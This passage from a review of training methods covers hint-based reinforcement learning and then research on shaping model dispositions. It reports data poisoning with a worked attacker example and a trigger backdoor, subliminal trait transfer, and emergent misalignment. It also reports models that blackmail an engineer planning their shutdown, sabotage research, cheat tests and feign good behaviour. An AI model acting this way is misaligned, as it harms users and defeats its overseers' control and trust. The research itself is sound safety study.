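Self-written hints improved results by one to two points over practice alone. Hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 gave no improvement, although the method that supplied them differed in other ways. In a closer comparison by Liao's team, self-written hints and hints from GPT-5 gave similar results for the same amount of training. A small model can therefore write useful hints for itself, but only because it has the reference solution to work from.

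The gain from the trained hint-writer is harder to interpret because some of the model's advantage over self-written hints may come from greater skill at mathematics. It started as a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, from the same family as the strongest student in the table, and its students were the two weaker ones. Training it with the reliance score added 0.9 points with the Llama student and 1.5 with the Qwen2.5 student, compared with training it without the score.

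Liao's team gave the model a hint while it wrote its attempts, then left the hint out of the calculation that updates the model, as if it had worked without help. Average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint was kept in both steps. The ability apparently transfers better when the update includes the hint the model had.

### Sub-questions and corrections

A teacher can also divide a problem into sub-questions. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares an ordered series of them for each training problem and uses it when the student succeeds in fewer than half its attempts. The student sees the sub-questions but not their answers, which a program keeps for checking.

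For the problem about bases, the first sub-question might ask for an expression for 17 in base *b*, the second for the constant left after cancelling *b*, and the third for that constant's divisors greater than 16. The student earns credit for a sub-question only if it has answered all the earlier ones correctly. With three sub-questions, a student that gets only the first two right receives a third of the full reward, and one that gets only the third right, perhaps by a lucky guess, receives nothing.

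With an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary practice, even though Liu and colleagues gave ordinary practice as many updates as this stage and a later one combined. The later stage rewarded clearer and shorter reasoning, and raised accuracy only to 66.4%. The student got both a plan for the solution and a reward for partial progress, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

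*MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the student while it works. In mathematics, the student writes 512 tokens at a time, and a judge model reviews each piece, up to four times per answer. If the judge finds a mistake, it deletes everything from the first wrong step onward, writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and lets the student continue. The corrections stop after an early phase of training, and the student then practises alone.

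A few corrections can lead to solutions that the student would almost never find alone. If the student gives each correct token a probability of at least 1%, correcting three tokens can make a solution up to a million times more likely. But a solution with too many corrections may be so unlike the student's own writing that the student can't learn from it. A moderate amount of correction worked best in the experiments. Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 9.4 percentage points over the best competing method on mathematics and programming tests, with students of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. When a corrected attempt succeeds, the student also learns to produce the corrections, so the method is partly a demonstration.

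Baidu's 2026 technical report on ERNIE 5.0, a commercial model, describes giving the model partial solutions to hard problems as hints and reducing them as training continues. This suggests that the approach is practical for large models. But Baidu combined many methods to build the model, so we can't tell from its final scores how much the hints contributed.

These designs differ in the source of the knowledge that the student lacks. In POPE, it comes from the human who wrote the solution. In SAGE, it comes from DeepSeek-R1, even though the student writes the hints. Xia's hint-writer adds knowledge of what the student gets wrong. In SCOPE-RL, the knowledge comes from the choice of sub-questions and their stored answers. In MINTRL, it usually comes from the judge model, though the judge can be the student itself with access to extra information. In ERNIE 5.0, it comes from whoever or whatever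 produced the partial solutions used as hints.

### Would more unaided practice have done as well?

A model would probably have solved many of the problems without hints. Liao's team counted the training problems that a model never solved during training. For the Qwen3 model, these made up 1.3% of problems with ordinary practice and 1.0% with hints. For the much weaker Llama model, they made up 40.2% with ordinary practice and 30.0% with hints, but the 30.0% figure treats a problem as solved even if the model solved it only with a hint.

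Hints also take time that could have gone into practice. For the same number of updates, training the Qwen2.5 model with self-written hints took 2.3 times as long as ordinary practice, and training it with the hint-writer took about 2.6 times as long. A faster version of SAGE took 1.2 times as long and scored 0.8 points higher than practice alone. Neither team gave ordinary practice the extra time. Both teams also tested each method at several points in training and reported results from the point with the highest test accuracy, which makes small differences less reliable.

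Another experiment by Liao's team is better evidence that some problems need hints. They trained the Qwen3 model on about 4,500 problems it had never solved during an earlier training run, giving it 32 attempts at each problem per update. Without hints, its average score on the six tests rose only from 53.3% to 54.1%, and further training lowered it. With self-written hints of medium strength, the average reached 58.3%.

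Even this doesn't prove that the model could never have found the solutions alone. A stronger test would give the unaided model more attempts until it had used as much computing time as the taught one, then check which problems only the taught model could solve. Separate results for AdaBack on parity suggest that on some tasks an unaided model would need far more practice than any computing budget allows.

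Most of this evidence comes from models with one to eight billion parameters that practised mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Xia's students also improved on general science and knowledge tests, but nobody in these studies trained a model on work that is hard to check. The methods also need training problems that someone has already solved, unless a judge model can correct mistakes without a reference. Qu and colleagues add that a model that lacks the knowledge to understand or continue a hint may have to learn from the full solution instead.

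## Can a teacher control what kind of agent develops?

The teaching described so far mostly aims to give an agent an ability, such as solving an equation or opening a door. A teacher may also want to set a disposition, meaning what an agent tends to do when it could do several things. If a model can write both safe and unsafe code, its disposition determines which kind a user gets. Teachers can change a language model's disposition a great deal, sometimes with a few thousand examples. They have much less control over how far the change spreads, and tests that resemble the lessons often fail to reveal the spread.

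### Steering a known learner

In the theory of teaching, a teacher who chooses the examples can choose the resulting model. Liu and Zhu calculate the teaching dimension, which is the fewest examples a teacher needs to produce one exact model when the teacher knows the learner's algorithm. For a support vector machine whose boundary passes through the origin, it is λ‖θ‖² rounded up, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and ‖θ‖ is the length of the target's weight vector. With a penalty of 1 and a length of 10, the teacher needs 100 examples. A stronger penalty increases the number of examples any teacher needs to produce large weights.

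The calculation is the same if the teacher is an attacker. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a training set so that the learner learns a model the attacker wants. Zhu and colleagues describe this as seeking a small change to the data that makes the trained model meet a chosen condition, such as accepting a particular spam message. Liu and Zhu point out that the teaching dimension therefore also measures how hard poisoning is.

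Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin by least squares, and its data are ten copies of the point (1, 1). The slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 10/10, or 1. An attacker who wants a slope of 2 can add the single point (10, 21), because (10 + 210)/(10 + 100) = 2. An honest teacher who knows that the ten points are wrong and the true slope is 2 could add (100, 200), which gives a slope of about 1.999. Defenders can do the same arithmetic, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using a model of the attacker to flag the examples most likely to be planted for analysts to check first.

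Poisoning also works on language models. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text.

The theory assumes that the teacher can predict what the learner will learn from the data. Developers of language models know their training algorithm exactly, but they usually have to run it to find out how a training set will affect the model, and the results have sometimes surprised them.

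### Traits passed on through numbers

A student can pick up a disposition from lessons that never mention it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction did not have this effect. The researchers called this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

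Harmful traits could pass to students in the same way. Earlier fine-tuning had made one teacher misaligned, meaning that it tended to behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The trait passed reliably only between models that started from the same weights, or very similar ones. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not transfer the preference to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. Putting the numbers in the prompt instead of training on them also had no effect, so they probably did not encode the preference in a way that any capable model could read.

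Cloud and colleagues explained the condition with a theorem about small training steps. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in that output. The teacher's output has moved by *J*Δ, and the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

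Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student never moves away from the teacher.

For example, a model might have two weights, *u* and *v*, that both start at zero. Its preference for owls equals *u*, and its score for the digit 7 equals *u* + *v*. Training raises the teacher's *u* to 1, so its score for 7 rises to 1. If a student with the same starting weights is trained only to match that score, both its weights rise to 0.5, and so does its preference for owls. If the student had different starting weights, its score for 7 might not depend on *u*, and it would not pick up the preference.

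The theorem covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends heavily on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. In Qwen2.5, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer.

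Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. With an empty prompt, the figure was about 13%. It was 97.9% when both training and testing used a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT.

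Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, and they found none in Llama 3.1. But they could not check whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning. Other researchers have found the effect in more ordinary lessons:

- Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained students on paraphrases by a teacher that had been told to love an animal. The students' preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.
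- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of task. In summarisation, a preference for whales passed almost every time and one for giraffes never did.
- Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student trained on number sequences as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

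*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the transfer of traits, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This supports the idea that the effect comes from incidental features of the weights, not from meaning in the numbers. A developer who distils one version of a model into another therefore can't rule out unwanted traits by reading the training data. Using a teacher whose starting weights differ from the student's is a better precaution.

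### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Teaching an agent a narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, its rate of misaligned answers was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

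Two comparisons suggest that the model had learned what kind of assistant to be. Training on secure code for the same tasks did not make it misaligned. Training on the same insecure code also did not make it misaligned on ordinary tests when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The insecure answers were identical, but they implied an assistant that helps a teacher when the user gave such a purpose, and one that harms its users when the user did not. Context mattered in a similar way for the preschoolers with the squeaking toy.

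Harmless training examples can also make a model misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while one trained on popular tastes did not. A developer who removes every dangerous example from a training set may still teach something unintended.

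### Telling the model how to read a flawed lesson

Tan and colleagues used the effect of context as a training method. When a training set demonstrates an unwanted behavior, the developer adds an instruction to behave that way, then removes the instruction after training. In their simplest test, every answer in the training set was in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. With an instruction to use capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but used ordinary letters.

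The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without it. This worked for models trained on insecure code, cheating on tests or unpopular tastes, and they still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues also found early evidence that the method can block subliminal learning.

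The researchers' explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model. When a model learns to imitate an answer, the push on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If an ordinary assistant would write a malicious answer 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises this to 90%, the push is 0.1, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behavior to change. To test this, the researchers invented two characters, Alice, who writes in capitals, and Bob, who writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on knowing about these characters worked only after the model had learned who they were.

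Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on other flawed training data. One dataset consisted entirely of programs that cheated by returning the answer to the one test shown in the problem. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passes only that test, a small Qwen model cheated less and solved more problems than after the same training without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it also did better than before training, probably because the cheating programs still taught it correct syntax.

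Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could measure this. But small differences in wording mattered. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

A more serious weakness is that the repairs may only hide the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) took models that looked safe after various repairs and tested them with questions that resembled their training examples. They asked the insecure-code models to answer in the form of a Python string. They asked a model trained on a mixture of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes about fishing or the sea.

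| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | at most about 2% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
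| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

Harmless training afterwards worked much better than mixing in harmless examples, though it did not remove the behaviour completely. The last row shows that the legitimate reason in Betley's comparison did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1, although GPT-4o showed almost none in the same test.

Inoculation left similar traces. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, which can lead a model to adopt his identity. They inoculated the model during training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without any instruction, the inoculated model almost never said that it was Hitler, while a model trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. With the original instruction, the inoculated model said so nearly every time,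 and it often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After inoculation with a different instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the Hitler identity, so the outcome depends on the instruction's wording.

Training on the model's own answers reduced misalignment in some models. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When they later restored that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 22% if it had trained on another model's. Including the reasoning before each answer also reduced misalignment.

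Later work has not removed the weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier training stage and used an invented word to mark the bad examples. Every related cue tested still raised misalignment, and phrases that negated the instruction often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. Developers might use this to find dangerous prompts before release.

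### Teaching the reasons

Another approach is to teach the principle behind good behaviour and hope that the model applies it to new cases. The developer Anthropic found that its Claude models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email assistant learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

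In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe several attempts to correct this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always did the right thing. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

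They then wrote new answers to dilemmas of this kind, in which the assistant still did the right thing but also discussed its values and the reasons for its choice. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training lowered it to about 1%. The new answers may have differed from the old ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. But it does show that demonstrations of correct choices can teach little even when they closely resemble the test.

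The most efficient lessons did not resemble the test. A user faced an ethical problem, and the assistant gave advice guided by Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. About 3 million tokens of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude compared each answer with the constitution and rewrote it.

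Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, written to resemble ordinary pre-training text. In one series of experiments, training on a large set of these lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model must have generalised from them to some extent.

Another disadvantage of training directly on the dilemmas was that it improved the model's test score more than its disposition. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

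These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the researchers say the tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Even after training on the constitution, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A teacher can therefore train a model to describe a character's intended beliefs without getting it to always answer as that character.

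### Values taught early

Developers normally teach values after pre-training, when the model has already learned from a great deal of text about how people expect AI to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether that text matters. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

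The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Pre-training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
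| With AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model, at 45%, is better described as having little preference than as being inclined to misbehave. The good examples gave it a strong preference for behaving well, which carried over to new scenarios. Adding good examples also helped more than removing bad ones.

All the models then went through the same later training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, so a model's final behaviour does not simply follow the behaviour described in its early training text.

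The good examples could be added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, misalignment after the later training stages was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many of these documents. Each figure comes from one training run, and adding the documents lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

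*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied more directly when safety lessons began. The researchers pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The lessons consisted of refusals and of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and most experiments also marked harmful text with a special token. The lessons began at the start of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text.

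With ordinary text generation, models that started the lessons after 20% or 60% were generally the safest. Models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe before any further training, perhaps because they had never learned what to refuse. Starting the lessons at the beginning worked best with a generation method that used the special token to avoid harmful continuations. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 0% or 20% was best with ordinary generation. A later start meant fewer safety lessons in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of timing and amount.

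### When the student knows more

A teacher who sets a disposition has to recognise good behaviour, which may become difficult if the student knows more than the teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in their 2023 work on what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They replaced the human teacher with a weak language model, which labelled a set of questions with some mistakes, and a stronger model learned from those labels.

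They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

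Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher recovered about half the performance gap on a range of language tasks. That rose to nearly 80% when training let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers where they disagreed with the labels. GPT-4 could surpass its teacher because pre-training had already given it most of the ability, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do.

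The method worked much less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing when the teacher was far weaker. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This task is the closest to teaching a disposition, because a model that predicts people's preferences can supply the rewards for training an assistant.

Moses Charikar and colleagues showed in 2024 when a student should improve on its teacher. In a simplified setting, the student's average squared error is at most the teacher's error minus the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the difference is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student improves on the teacher by not reproducing its mistakes. The proof assumes the student can represent the truth, and it doesn't cover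 a student flexible enough to copy every mistake.

A teacher can also train a stronger student by labelling only what the teacher understands. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. A person might then teach good behaviour in simple cases and rely on the student to extend it. The same year, Wenkai Yang and colleagues tested a danger in this approach by giving strong models a second goal that conflicted with the weak teacher's. The models sometimes behaved well where the teacher knew the answer and badly where it did not. This happened more often as the gap between teacher and student grew.

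### Whether early guidance lasts

Some researchers expect early guidance to set a lasting direction. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, which found that language models resist later training and tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training. The models Tice and colleagues trained kept much of the benefit of good examples through two further stages of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on text about the constitution stayed ahead of others during reinforcement learning and continued to improve. Bad lessons can last too, as they did in the insecure-code model after 10,000 harmless conversations.

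Others expect later training for performance to override whatever came before. Sam and colleagues point to earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. Rewards can also create a disposition that nobody intended. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model some ways to cheat the tests in coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat in training, it also began to sabotage work and feign good behaviour. Later training on human preferences made it behave well in conversation but not always when it worked on tasks by itself. Inoculation greatly reduced the wider misalignment, even though the model still cheated.

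The evidence that values last does not resolve this concern. The reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier lessons also encouraged. They say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they found that good examples in pre-training gave no protection against emergent misalignment. In a fair test, researchers would take two models that differ only in their early lessons, train both for a long time on tasks that reward cheating, and then examine how they behave in situations unlike any of their lessons.
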